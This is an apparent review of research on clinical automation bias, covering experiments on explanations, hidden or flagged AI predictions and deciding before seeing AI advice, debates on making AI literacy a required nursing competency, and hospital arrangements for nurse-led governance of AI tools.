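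Neither experiment shows that a written explanation helps people catch more errors than the answer alone, so the two conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They still differ in that explanations made laypeople much easier to mislead but had no such effect on the radiologists. Expertise is the most likely reason. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience and could compare each step of the explanation with the scan, while a layperson told that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one.

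The way the researchers produced the explanations may matter too. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and a language model then wrote a justification for it, whether or not the prediction was correct. In the radiology study, GPT-4's reasoning led up to its diagnosis, so a flaw might be easier to spot, though Spitzer and colleagues note that such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 that are now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also give more convincing justifications for them.

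A ward nurse is closer to the radiologist when an alert cites something she can check at the bedside, such as fast breathing, and closer to the layperson when it cites the weight a model gives to a laboratory trend. This suggests that explanations in early-warning tools should point to findings a nurse can confirm or refute, and show the time of the last measurement.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven nurses and seven doctors from Australian intensive care units. They found that explanations mattered most for establishing trust in a new tool and less as clinicians became familiar with it. The clinicians also weren't much concerned when two methods gave different explanations for the same alert, provided the alert was accurate. However, all the alerts in the interviews were accurate. On a shift, clinicians don't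 know in advance whether an alert is accurate, and a disagreement between explanations might be one of the few signs that something is wrong.

### Hiding or marking doubtful advice

If wrong predictions mislead people, a tool could withhold the ones most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. In principle, clinicians would then decide those cases as they would have without AI, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that they don't quite do so.

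In one study, 259 clinicians in nine US states, including 191 physicians and 66 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient can't breathe well enough. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each cause called for different treatment. The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

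| On the conditions the AI got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back down to the level without AI, but it did not reduce omitted ones. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, about ten more went without it than when clinicians worked alone, as many as when the AI gave misleading predictions. Clinicians had ticked a box beforehand confirming that a hidden prediction did not mean the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they still took it that way, or gave more weight to the conditions the AI did mention.

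The test also favored the method, because the researchers already knew the patients' diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real tool would have to use its own uncertainty to estimate which predictions were wrong, and it would miss some.

Among clinicians who had never used decision support, the share of needed treatments they omitted was 13 percentage points higher when predictions were hidden than when they worked alone. Among those who had used it, the share was 2 points higher. Experience may teach people how to interpret a missing prediction, which would favour practice with the actual tool over lectures. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

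If an early-warning tool leaves a patient's score blank because its prediction is too uncertain, a busy nurse may make an omission error by treating the blank as a low score and not assessing the patient. A display that read "no score, assess this patient" would at least tell the nurse what to do, though that wording would need its own test.

Another option is to show the advice with a signal of how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of scores from three language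 models from different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is among the more promising results because the cues improved scores on a mix of good and bad advice. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The method also requires three more models to check each answer, and it adds a second automated judgment that people can trust too much. If all the models made the same mistake, the signal would make a wrong answer look reliable.

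### Deciding before seeing the answer

When a nurse commits to an assessment before seeing the AI's score, the score can't anchor it, and she has to notice when the two disagree. Nurses already describe this remedy as "think first, consult second". Xu and colleagues tested a version of it by showing some participants the AI's answer from the start and others only after they had made their own diagnosis.

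The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among laypeople or physicians, but seeing the AI first tended to make people more deferential. Among physicians, the largest increase in deference was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the human decide first. It is good evidence that the order affects how people rely on the AI, but little evidence that deciding first would reduce a hospital's overall errors.

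Earlier research helps to explain why. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which deciding first made people accept less of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In Tajima's formula, this lowers R, the share of advice a nurse follows, without making her better at choosing which advice to follow. On this model, deciding first reduces her errors only if the tool is less accurate than she is. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and deciding first reduces R from 0.9 to 0.7. Her error rate falls from 29% to 27% with a tool that is right 70% of the time, but rises from 11% to 13% with one that is right 90% of the time.

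It might work better on a ward, where writing down an assessment means going to look at the patient. None of the experiments could test this, because all participants judged from the same screen, whatever the order.

These systems slow users down and irritate them. Users in the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues cite found them less useful. In one experiment with non-experts under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who saw it later, and about as accurately. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which early suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses but late ones barely helped. A hospital could show high scores immediately and hide the rest until the nurse has assessed the patient, but nurses would soon learn to infer that a hidden score was not high.

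### Information without a recommendation

A tool can also organise the evidence without recommending a decision. Clinicians then have no recommendation to defer to, although a poor selection of facts could still mislead them. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this idea for trauma resuscitation, the first minutes of treating a badly injured child. They recruited 35 surgeons, other physicians and advanced practice providers from six health systems. Under a time limit, the participants decided in 12 simulated cases whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

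Participants worked through some cases without AI support, some with a running summary of the patient's information, and some with the summary followed by a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong. They decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than with no support, while the summary alone brought no significant improvement. The difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a recommendation is better, and 35 people are too few to show that the two are equal.

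Neither kind of support slowed people down. Because the recommendation came at the end, many participants had already made up their minds and used it as a check, which is close to having them decide first. Some liked having the check, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

Leaving out the AI's recommendation may help users learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which online participants made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI, but those who got a recommendation after deciding did not. For a new nurse who is still developing judgment, a good summary might therefore be better than a recommendation, even if the recommendation would make her slightly more accurate on that shift.

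### Limiting the harm from errors that remain

People will still follow some wrong advice with any of these remedies in place. Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues plan for this in *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* with a bowtie analysis, a method from industrial safety. The analysis uses a diagram with the unwanted event in the middle. The left side shows its causes and the barriers that could prevent it, and the right side shows its consequences and the barriers that could limit the damage. The researchers propose preventive measures for the design of decision support and further measures for after a hospital starts using it, and they call for quantitative evaluations of these proposals.

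For the man recovering from bowel surgery, the event in the middle would be his nurse accepting a low score instead of examining him. A barrier on the left might be a display showing that his last recorded breathing rate is six hours old. On the right, the hospital could require a full set of vital signs every four hours, however low the score, or let his daughter call the rapid response team.

The experiments tested only the barriers on the left, which work by changing what the clinician decides. The barriers on the right don't depend on the nurse recognising a bad prediction, but they take staff time for every patient, including the many whose low scores are correct.

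The table lists the remedies with the people who tested them. No bedside nurses took part in any of the experiments.

| Remedy | Participants | Effect | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour AI-literacy course | 44 physicians, all trained | Wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 points; effect of the course itself unknown | None |
| Written explanation | 623 laypeople | Larger gain from right advice and larger loss from wrong advice | None |
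| Written explanation | 153 primary care physicians | No significant difference in accuracy from the bare answer; better-calibrated confidence | None |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 101 radiologists | 7.2 points more accurate than with the bare answer, but no better at rejecting wrong advice | None |
| Explanations in deterioration alerts | 14 intensive care clinicians | Interviews only; helped to establish trust | 7 |
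| Hiding wrong predictions | 259 hospital clinicians | Fewer unneeded treatments than when wrong predictions were shown, but as many omitted ones | Nurse practitioners only |
| Accuracy figure and case-by-case signal | 72 AI-trained physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher | None |
| Deciding first | 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians | Less deference in most groups; no difference in final accuracy | None |
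| Organised information without a recommendation | 35 trauma providers | No significant improvement over no AI | No bedside nurses |
| Organised information with a recommendation | The same 35 trauma providers | More correct decisions than with no AI | No bedside nurses |

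## Whether AI literacy should be a required nursing competency

Nursing organisations are already asking for AI training to become a standard part of the profession, although no bedside nurses took part in the experiments on reducing over-reliance. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI tools, judge their outputs and recognise their limits. A competency is an ability that a nurse must demonstrate to a set standard in education, licensing or employment. To make AI literacy a competency, someone would have to write the standard, teach nurses to meet it, test them against it and decide what happens to those who fail.

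### How an ability becomes a requirement

In the United States, several bodies can make an ability compulsory, each for a different group of nurses.

1. **Curriculum standards.** A professional association lists what graduates should be able to do. For four-year colleges and universities, the current list is AACN's *The Essentials* (2026), from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing. Its informatics section covers decision support and emerging technologies but does not name AI among the abilities it lists.
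2. **Accreditation.** An accreditor checks schools against such standards. The Commission on Collegiate Nursing Education (CCNE), AACN's autonomous accrediting arm, makes bachelor's and graduate programmes incorporate parts of the Essentials. Community colleges, which train many US nurses, use other accreditors.
3. **Licensing examination.** New registered nurses must pass the NCLEX-RN, an exam run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. Adding an ability to the exam would affect every school, because schools need their graduates to pass. The exam already tests clinical judgment through case studies, so it could include a misleading risk score without a separate section on AI. Zhong, Spector and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era*, a review written mostly by the council's own staff, found that guidelines on AI specifically for nursing were still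 scarce in the United States.
4. **Continuing education.** State boards decide what nurses must study to renew their licences, and some states require no hours at all. These rules could reach nurses who qualified before hospitals had AI tools. The American Nurses Association (ANA) wants AI education at every career stage, but it cannot impose this on a state.
5. **Employer checks.** A hospital can make nurses show that they can use a new infusion pump before they use it on patients, and it could do the same for an early-warning tool. This is probably the fastest route, because no outside body has to agree. Hoelscher and Pugh (2025), in *N.U.R.S.E.S. embracing artificial intelligence*, urge nurse leaders to provide funded, protected time for AI training, which suggests that nurses cannot yet count on getting it.

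### AI in the 2026 Essentials

The 2026 edition of the Essentials leaves AI within informatics, one of its ten domains. The glossary entry for informatics describes AI and machine learning as emerging topics in the field and cites a 2021 source. Three of the sub-competencies for new nurses apply to AI without naming it. Graduates should be able to evaluate how decision support tools affect clinical judgment and safe care, examine how emerging technologies influence clinical decisions, and discuss how clinical judgment and critical thinking "must prevail" in the presence of information technology.

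A student could do all of this in an essay without deciding what to do about a patient. The last item is also only partly right, because a nurse who always followed their own judgment would override correct alerts as well as false ones.

Schools may also be able to avoid these items. CCNE requires the ten domains, eight concepts and 45 broader competencies, but not the sub-competencies. A school that taught students to use electronic records safely but never showed them a risk score could argue that it met CCNE's requirement. AACN, however, expects schools to produce evidence that students have attained the entry-level sub-competencies.

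AACN devoted a meeting to AI in July 2025, nine months before it updated the Essentials. AACN says the changes help schools keep to federal standards and fit its own framework on access, connection and engagement. Only two items in the informatics domain changed, and neither mentions AI. Because the update had a different purpose, the omission is weak evidence that AACN opposes an AI competency.

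### How well prepared nurses and educators are

Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 300 nursing schools by Wolters Kluwer and the National League for Nursing (NLN), an organisation for nurse educators. Only 17% of programmes offered coursework in generative AI, and 5% taught big data concepts. Among schools with more than 150 students, 60% planned to add generative AI, compared with 46% of smaller schools.

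These figures do not show how many students learn to question a sepsis score produced by predictive AI, which a lecturer might cover under informatics or patient safety. They are still low compared with the 70% of nurses in Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey who used generative AI at work every week. Plans will also take years to affect hospitals, since a student who begins a four-year degree in 2029 will not qualify until 2033.

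In *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals who used tools such as AI triage systems every day. The nurses wanted to be able to think critically about AI output, operate the devices and handle emergencies, and recognise data security and ethical risks. The researchers asked them which abilities they lacked, so the study reveals gaps that nurses are aware of, but a nurse who follows wrong scores without noticing would be unlikely to mention it.

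Educators may be no better prepared. AACN's *2025 Thought Leaders Assembly* (2025), the report of a July 2025 meeting of 33 participants from 16 nursing schools, lists limited expertise among nurse educators and researchers as a challenge. AACN (2026) has announced a workshop for January 2027 on using AI to map competencies, find gaps in a curriculum and write marking criteria, but these skills would not necessarily prepare a lecturer to teach students to question a risk score.

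### What the proposals would require

In September 2025, the NLN called for national standards of AI literacy and competency for licensed nurses. It wants to separate foundational knowledge from the advanced skills needed to apply AI in clinical decisions and patient monitoring. Schools could misread these labels as a reason to postpone teaching the advanced skills, even though a new graduate may have to respond to a risk score on her first shift.

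Hoelscher and Pugh's framework is the broadest. Its six parts cover the basics of AI, strategic use, pitfalls, training, ethics, and nurses' role in shaping what comes next. Hoelscher and Pugh ask nurses to understand concepts such as machine learning and data mining, and suggest that nurses become proficient in interpreting data. They cite four sources for their list of competencies, including Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The list may still be sound, but a licensing board would need better grounds to refuse someone a licence.

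The ANA's proposal appears to be the strictest. Pennic (2026), in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, writes that the association wants mandatory AI literacy for all registered nurses. "Mandatory" may be Pennic's word, since Meadowlands Media gives the recommendation as "Advancing AI literacy and competence". According to Pennic, the report also includes a requirement that nurses understand how a tool generates its outputs. Almost no bedside nurse could meet this requirement if it meant understanding the inner workings of a complex model. It would be more realistic to require nurses to know which information the tool uses, how recent it is and what the tool cannot detect.

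Outside the United States, the Australian College of Nursing's *Position Statement Artificial Intelligence* suggests that nursing degrees could include two existing national documents. One is a digital health capability framework for nurses and midwives from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. In Canada, Carleton University included AI in the learning outcomes of a three-year nursing degree due to start in September 2025. Carleton can require its own students to meet those outcomes, which the professional associations cannot do, but it has no influence over nurses who trained elsewhere.

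| Proposal | Content | Who would need it | How they would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLN | Basic functions, ethics and social effects, then use in clinical decisions, monitoring and workflow | Licensed nurses, at two levels | Educators would learn to assess it, but the announcement sets no pass standard |
| Hoelscher and Pugh | AI concepts, data, ethics, critical thinking and collaboration | The whole profession, with many duties for leaders | No test |
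| ANA, as described by Pennic | AI literacy, including how tools generate outputs | All registered nurses | Continuing education is mentioned, but not a test |
| Australian College of Nursing | What counts as an AI product and how algorithms contribute to decisions | Nurses and nursing students | Universities would have to decide |
| Carleton University | Effective and ethical use of AI | Its own nursing students | Through the degree's learning outcomes |

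The proposals agree more on what nurses should study than on what they should be able to do. AACN defines a competency as an observable ability, so someone has to turn "awareness of ethical implications" into a task before anyone can observe it at a bedside.

### A test with a misleading score

Hoelscher and Pugh say nurses need to evaluate AI-generated recommendations and make informed judgments of their own. This item in their list is easy to turn into a task. Suppose a final-year student enters a simulation room where an actor plays the man recovering from bowel surgery. The screen shows a low risk of deterioration, but the last recorded breathing rate is six hours old. The man is quiet, is taking 24 breaths a minute and has passed little urine.

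To pass, the student would have to:

- examine him and count his breaths, whatever the score
- notice that the score relies on an old reading, and record a new one
- call the surgeon or the rapid response team without waiting for the score to change, and describe the findings
- record what happened and report the misleading score through the hospital's usual channel

A student would fail if she noticed the conflict but waited for the next score, or if she could explain a neural network but never counted the man's breaths. A student who did everything on the list would pass even if she could not define machine learning.

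The examiner should not tell students that the exercise is about AI, because they would then look for an error. The test also needs more than one patient, with the tool right in some cases and wrong in others, so that a student who ignores every tool does not pass.

| Simulated patient | Score | What the student can find | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man after bowel surgery | Low, wrong | Quiet, breathing fast, little urine | Call for help |
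| Woman with heart failure, just back from the bathroom | High, wrong | Pulse and breathing settle with rest, no sign of infection | Recheck her, and ask a doctor to review the protocol before giving fluid |
| Cheerful woman who says she feels fine | High, right | Blood pressure has fallen at each of the last three checks | Call for help |
| Man asleep after a minor operation | Low, right | Wakes easily, normal vital signs | Continue routine checks |

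A student who always follows the score gets two of the four cases right. So does one who always rejects it, one who always treats the patient as an emergency, and one who never does. Suppose the school runs two versions of each case, eight in all, and passes students who respond correctly to at least seven and do not miss a deteriorating patient. Someone guessing at random would have about a 2% chance of passing. But a student who gets each case right 90% of the time would fail about 38% of attempts, so the school would have to allow resits or set a lower standard.

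The school would also need versions of the cases without a score. A student who misses the man's sepsis when no score is shown needs more clinical teaching, and her mistake is not evidence of how well she uses AI. If she recognises it without the score but misses it when the score is low, the tool has probably misled her. Practising nurses should take the same test before a school sets the pass mark, because it would be unfair to hold students to a standard that most experienced nurses cannot meet.

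Testing 150 students on eight ten-minute cases each takes 200 hours, not counting the versions without scores. The licensing exam could present the same conflict in far less time with a written case. But a student who reads "24 breaths a minute" on a screen has not had to decide to count the breaths, so a written case tests what Christine Tanner calls interpreting and largely leaves out noticing.

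### The case for requiring it

Nurses already work with AI tools and answer for the results. If a licensing board can ask why a nurse followed a wrong score, it seems reasonable to make sure beforehand that nurses know scores can be wrong. Without a shared standard, what they know depends on where they trained and which hospital hired them. AACN cites wide variation in what graduates can do as a general reason for moving to competencies.

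In McKinsey's survey, 23% of nurses reported no AI use, according to Particle News' *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails as AI Use Climbs in US Nursing*. Some of them may not need AI literacy training yet, but a nurse who is unaware of AI scores running in the background may need it more than a colleague who knowingly uses a chatbot.

Voluntary AI courses are likely to attract mainly students who are already interested. Michael Cary, a nursing professor at Duke University, told AACN's meeting that AI is "not an add-on" but a core competency. However, his suggestions for building expertise included electives, small credentials and digital badges, all of which students can skip.

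A requirement could also help nurses bargain with their employers. A hospital that had to verify each nurse's competence with a tool would find it harder to introduce the tool abruptly with only a video for training.

### Objections to a requirement

Nursing students already have a great deal to learn. The Essentials alone contains 45 competencies, each with several sub-competencies, and every hour on machine learning has to come from something else. Taking those hours from clinical teaching might make over-reliance worse, since training in wound care seemed to protect the German clinicians from wrong advice.

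The best reply is to teach AI as part of clinical judgment. AACN defines clinical judgment as recognising cues, weighing hypotheses, acting and evaluating the outcome, and a risk score can be one of the cues. A school that already runs a sepsis simulation could put a misleading score on the screen and spend ten minutes discussing it afterwards. AACN wants schools to spread competencies across the curriculum instead of giving each its own course. A topic shared among all courses may not be taught in any of them, which is a good reason to test students on it.

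Integration also makes the shortage of prepared faculty less serious. An experienced clinical teacher doesn't need to understand how a model works to run the bowel surgery case, but does need to know how such tools commonly fail. NLN recommends workshops and work with data scientists. According to NLN (2026), it and Walden University launched an institute in May 2026 to help prepare educators. AACN's *AI in Nursing Education* lists seminars, including one in April 2026 on AI and clinical judgment. These are reasonable first steps, but seminars reach only the educators who choose to attend.

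Some of what students learn will be out of date before they graduate. Hoelscher and Pugh's 2025 glossary describes an AI agent as a system that assists patients with medical tasks, but by September 2026 Oracle Health was selling an agent to assist nurses. One speaker at AACN's 2025 meeting told participants that AI cannot reason, which would be a poor basis for teaching students about current models. NLN addresses this with a curriculum that schools can revise quickly.

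It would be better to require only knowledge that changes slowly. Products and model types will change, but nurses using any company's software will still need to know that a score can be based on old or incomplete data, that most alerts for a rare event may be false, and that the absence of an alert does not prove that a patient is safe.

A stronger objection is that there is only weak evidence that literacy prevents over-reliance. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong, so requiring nurses to attend a course could be expensive and have little effect. This is a strong argument against requiring attendance, but a weaker one against requiring nurses to pass a test like the one above, because the test would show whether the training had worked. It would not show whether nurses behave the same way six months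 later on a busy night shift, so a hospital would have to repeat it. If many competent nurses failed with a particular tool, the hospital should consider whether the tool or its display is at fault before retraining them.

### Who is responsible after the training

A requirement could also make it easier to blame nurses. If a hospital has certified all its nurses as AI-literate and an AI error then harms a patient, both the hospital and the vendor can say the nurse had learned to catch such errors. The report of the AACN meeting where Cary called for a core competency also warns that relying solely on clinicians to verify AI outputs is "an unreliable safety strategy" and may deskill them.

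Hospitals expect nurses to calculate drug doses correctly, but they also buy infusion pumps with dose limits because competent people make mistakes. AI literacy would likewise be a reasonable requirement as one safeguard among several. It would be a poor requirement if a hospital used it as a reason to skip local testing or to keep a tool that misleads staff.

Matching each of the nurse's duties with one for the hospital would reduce the risk. If a nurse must know a tool's common failures, the hospital should have to tell her what they are, and if she must examine a patient before accepting a score, it should have to give her enough time. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, placed its AI literacy duty on organisations that provide or use AI rather than leaving it to individual workers alone.

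### Different levels for different nurses

Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI literacy as a single standard, when nurses do not all need the same amount. The Essentials already distinguishes two levels in its section on decision support. New graduates should be able to evaluate how decision support tools affect their judgment, and nurses with advanced education should also be able to plan ways to influence how an organisation selects, implements and evaluates them.

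The requirement for all nurses could be limited to responding safely when a tool's output conflicts with what they see in the patient, and reporting the problem. Nurses already have to do much the same with a faulty monitor, and schools could test it before students qualify. The evidence on training is weak, but the case for this requirement is still good because nurses need this safe clinical behaviour anyway. The case for making every nurse study data mining is much weaker.

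Employers would add the local training that a school cannot provide. Alert thresholds for the same sepsis model differ between hospitals, so a nurse who changes jobs needs to learn the new threshold, what the local protocol requires and how to object to it. She would need another competency check when the hospital changes the model or the threshold, since an annual online module could easily miss such a change.

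Specialists need to know how to judge a model's sensitivity, look for groups of patients it works poorly for and monitor it after launch. Experts who met at the University of Pennsylvania in January 2025 called for AI literacy in graduate nursing education and a dedicated AI nursing role in clinical settings, according to AONL's *Experts say for AI literacy instruction needed in nursing education*. A group calling itself the American Board of Nursing Artificial Intelligence (2026) has announced a private certificate, which may become another route, though employers have no obligation to recognise it.

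Under this division of work, a bedside nurse relies on someone else having examined the model properly. A large teaching hospital may be able to employ a nurse for that job, but a small rural hospital may have nobody. Its nurses could all pass the bowel surgery test and still be unable to tell that the software misses one in three of their sepsis patients.

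## How hospitals organise nurse-led governance of clinical AI

Nurses who can spot a misleading score still have to work with the software their hospital has bought. Under nurse-led governance, nurses have decision-making power, not just an advisory role, in choosing, testing, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools. Nursing organisations pressed for a larger role in these decisions in 2026, with requests ranging from joining the discussions to having the power to stop a tool.

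### What the profession has asked for

On 22 April 2026, the American Nurses Association (ANA) held an invitation-only think tank for nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy, and it released their consensus report on 5 May. The announcement (ANA, 2026) does not name the participants or give the number who worked at the bedside, so the report is better evidence of what leaders agree on than of what staff nurses want.

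The leaders identified five risks:

- nurses losing professional judgment by relying too much on AI outputs
- unclear accountability and liability when a tool influences care
- biased algorithms that endanger patients or widen disparities
- extra mental work from badly introduced tools
- a lack of governance and standards specific to nursing

Meadowlands Media's *ANA Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on AI in Healthcare* says that most AI frameworks neither mention nursing nor fit bedside practice.

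The five actions were to issue nurse-led guardrails, compile a nursing AI playbook, advance AI literacy, strengthen advocacy on policy and regulation, and keep working with other sectors. Only the guardrails and the playbook would cover how a hospital should run a committee or test a tool. Pennic describes the playbook as practical guidance on implementation.

Most of the visible progress since then has been on AI literacy. The American Nurses Enterprise, the ANA's umbrella body, received $5 million for AI training, half from Google.org and half from the Johnson & Johnson Foundation, with priority for nurses in rural and underserved areas. It appointed a nurse, Rich Kenny, to the new post of vice president of AI and digital health programmes to lead the three-year project. The target is 250,000 nurses, according to Southwick (2026) in *Changes*. That is $20 a nurse, which might pay for an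 online course but not for time away from the ward.

The playbook is harder to find. In August 2026, the American Nurses Association's web page *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* offered the consensus report and described other projects, including a fellowship at ChristianaCare in which bedside nurses evaluate robots, but it did not mention a playbook. Hospitals that want written guidance can turn to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which released its own governance playbooks on 27 May with contributions from more than 150 people. Christopher Lee, a UCLA Health nurse who contributed, recalls in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the group made sure to explicitly name nurses among those who belong in AI governance.

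The American Academy of Nursing, whose members are elected nursing leaders, set out its position before the think tank met. Its board approved *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* on 25 February 2026. Three of the 13 recommendations concern how hospitals run AI. The Academy wants every AI policy to include standards for human oversight. It wants hospitals to assess workflow and fairness before they introduce a tool that could alter how nurses and patients interact. It also wants nurse scientists and nurse informaticists (specialists in clinical data and software) to take part in development, governance committees, purchasing and monitoring.

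That last recommendation leaves out staff nurses. Brad Goettl, the Enterprise's chief nursing officer, told Hagland that a hospital needs the expertise of both informaticists and staff nurses. An informaticist knows how an alert travels through the record, while a triage nurse knows what it is like to receive one halfway through assessing a patient.

The most practical proposals came from a summit at Florida State University. *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing*, by La Rosa, Beard and colleagues, reports that more than 50 participants ranked ideas by sticking dots on them, and governance came second, after workforce training. The participants called for template charters that hospitals could adapt, covering a committee's membership, authority and links with other committees. Anyone proposing a pilot would have to state its objectives, success criteria, safety monitoring and stopping rules.

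Their most useful idea is to write down who makes each decision and whether nursing input is "required, advisory, or determinative". The committee must hear from nurses before it decides if their input is required, and can ignore their opinion if it is advisory. Only determinative input, where the nurses' answer settles the matter, amounts to nurse-led governance.

This event had few staff nurses too. The 48 people on the roster were almost all academics, executives and company staff. The two who seem to work closest to a ward are the assistant manager of a neonatal intensive care unit and a registered nurse who is also a researcher at a Kenyan training college.

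### Who holds the budget, the approval and the off switch

Many hospitals have a single committee for all their AI tools, and a nurse may sit on it. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the committee dropped the vendor of an AI scribe during contract talks because the company could not meet its requirements on patient data. A committee like this can stop a tool, but the concern here was data use. If the only nurse on a committee of that size objected to a tool because of its effect on bedside care, she would have one vote in 25.

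Some hospitals use *shared governance*, in which councils of nurses help decide how they practise. Goettl told Southwick (2026), in *Nurses need a seat at the table in using AI*, that these hospitals tend to have a structure for nurses' input already. UCLA Health formed an AI focus group out of one of these councils in 2022. Its members, about 20 in all, include clinical nurses, educators and unit directors, and come from areas ranging from neonatal intensive care to the blood bank. Tools also go to a system-wide AI council, which checks them for bias and privacy problems. Donna Wellbaum, the chief nursing informatics officer, says in UCLA Health's *AI Tools are Reducing Burnout and Transforming Patient-Centered Care* that the hospital will not release a tool "that hasn't been validated by our nursing staff". If UCLA Health applies that rule strictly, nurses can block a tool.

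NYU Langone Health set up a Nursing Practice AI Review Committee in the fall of 2024, with the support of its chief nursing officer. Its members come from informatics, nursing leadership, professional development, quality and the health sciences library. The committee reviews proposals before they go to a central body of executives and IT staff. In a podcast about the committee, its members describe debating whether a project needs AI, which type, and where a person should review the output. They do not say whether the committee can stop a proposal.

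A hospital could also give its chief nursing officer, the executive in charge of nursing, a written veto over any tool that changes nurses' work. The nearest documented case is an informal objection. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that he staffed his data science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer pushed back.

The table shows how these arrangements would usually divide power, though a hospital's charter could change any of it.

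| Arrangement | Budget | Approval | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's seat on a general AI committee | Executives or the IT department | The committee, with one vote for the nurse | The committee; the nurse can ask for a review |
| Nursing AI council within shared governance | Executives or the IT department; the council may have none of its own | The central committee, unless the charter requires the council's agreement | The central committee, unless the charter lets the council suspend a tool |
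| Chief nursing officer's veto | The officer controls nursing money, but often not software money | The officer can refuse a tool that affects nursing | The officer, if the veto also covers tools already in use |

Giving the chief nursing officer a veto would be the quickest way to block a bad tool, but an executive under pressure to cut staffing costs may like a scheduling tool that staff nurses would reject. A council with the power to make final decisions represents those nurses better, provided enough of its members still look after patients.

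Because committees meet during office hours but alerts can also go wrong at night, a charter could let the nursing supervisor on duty suspend a tool until the next meeting. The committee would keep the power to withdraw it permanently.

Authority over individual outputs is much weaker than authority over how an AI tool is set up. At Summa Health in Ohio, nurses have "final interpretive authority" and check AI outputs before changing a patient's care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge*. This protects individual patients, but nurses who can't get an alert threshold changed will have to keep rejecting the false alerts it produces. Summa also places informaticists in governance roles, which could give its nurses a way to reach the people who set the threshold.

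### A fall-risk tool from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital with ten wards of 30 patients considers software that predicts falls. NYU Langone's committee has been reviewing a real tool of this kind. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what nurses could ask at each stage and how they could measure the answer.

1. **Need.** Do nurses lack a prediction, or do they lack the means to act on one? The hospital reviews 100 past falls and finds that nurses had already rated 70 of those patients as high-risk. A better score would mainly help the other 30. The 70 may have needed someone to answer the call bell sooner.
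2. **Choice of vendor.** What can the tool not see? It may read medicines and past falls from the chart but know nothing about loose slippers. The Academy wants disclosure of training data, updates and changes in performance, and La Rosa and colleagues advise against contracts that lock a hospital in during a pilot. A useful measure at this stage is how many patients per ward the tool flags at the vendor's recommended threshold.
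3. **Local validation.** Is it better than what nurses already use? The hospital runs the tool on the records of 1,000 past patients, 20 of whom fell. The Morse scale, a short checklist that nurses fill in, had flagged 400 patients, including 14 who fell. The tool flags 500, including 16 who fell, so it looks better. Set to flag only 400, it also finds 14, which is no improvement. Measuring how many falls each method catches *for the same number of flags* avoids this trap.
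4. **Trial without display.** Does the tool work on charts as nurses really complete them, with late entries and gaps? It runs on current patients, but nobody on the ward sees the scores. Staff count missed falls and the alerts each nurse would have received per shift. At 3 falls per 1,000 patient-days, one ward has only about three a month, too few to judge anything. All ten wards would have about 80 in three months.
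5. **Bedside test.** What do nurses do when the score is wrong? This is the place for joint activity testing. The cases might include a newly confused woman with a low score, and a man with a high score who needs to start walking after a hip operation. The measure is correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong scores.
6. **Approval.** What work does a flag create, and who will do it? If the protocol calls for a two-minute check every hour on each of 12 flagged patients, the ward spends 4.8 hours of nursing time on checks in a 12-hour shift. Without more staff, that time comes from other care. The committee should set a limit on added time, and its stopping rules, before launch.
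7. **Training.** Does everyone who will see the score know how it fails and how to override it, including night and agency staff? The measure is the share of nurses who respond correctly to misleading scores in a simulation.
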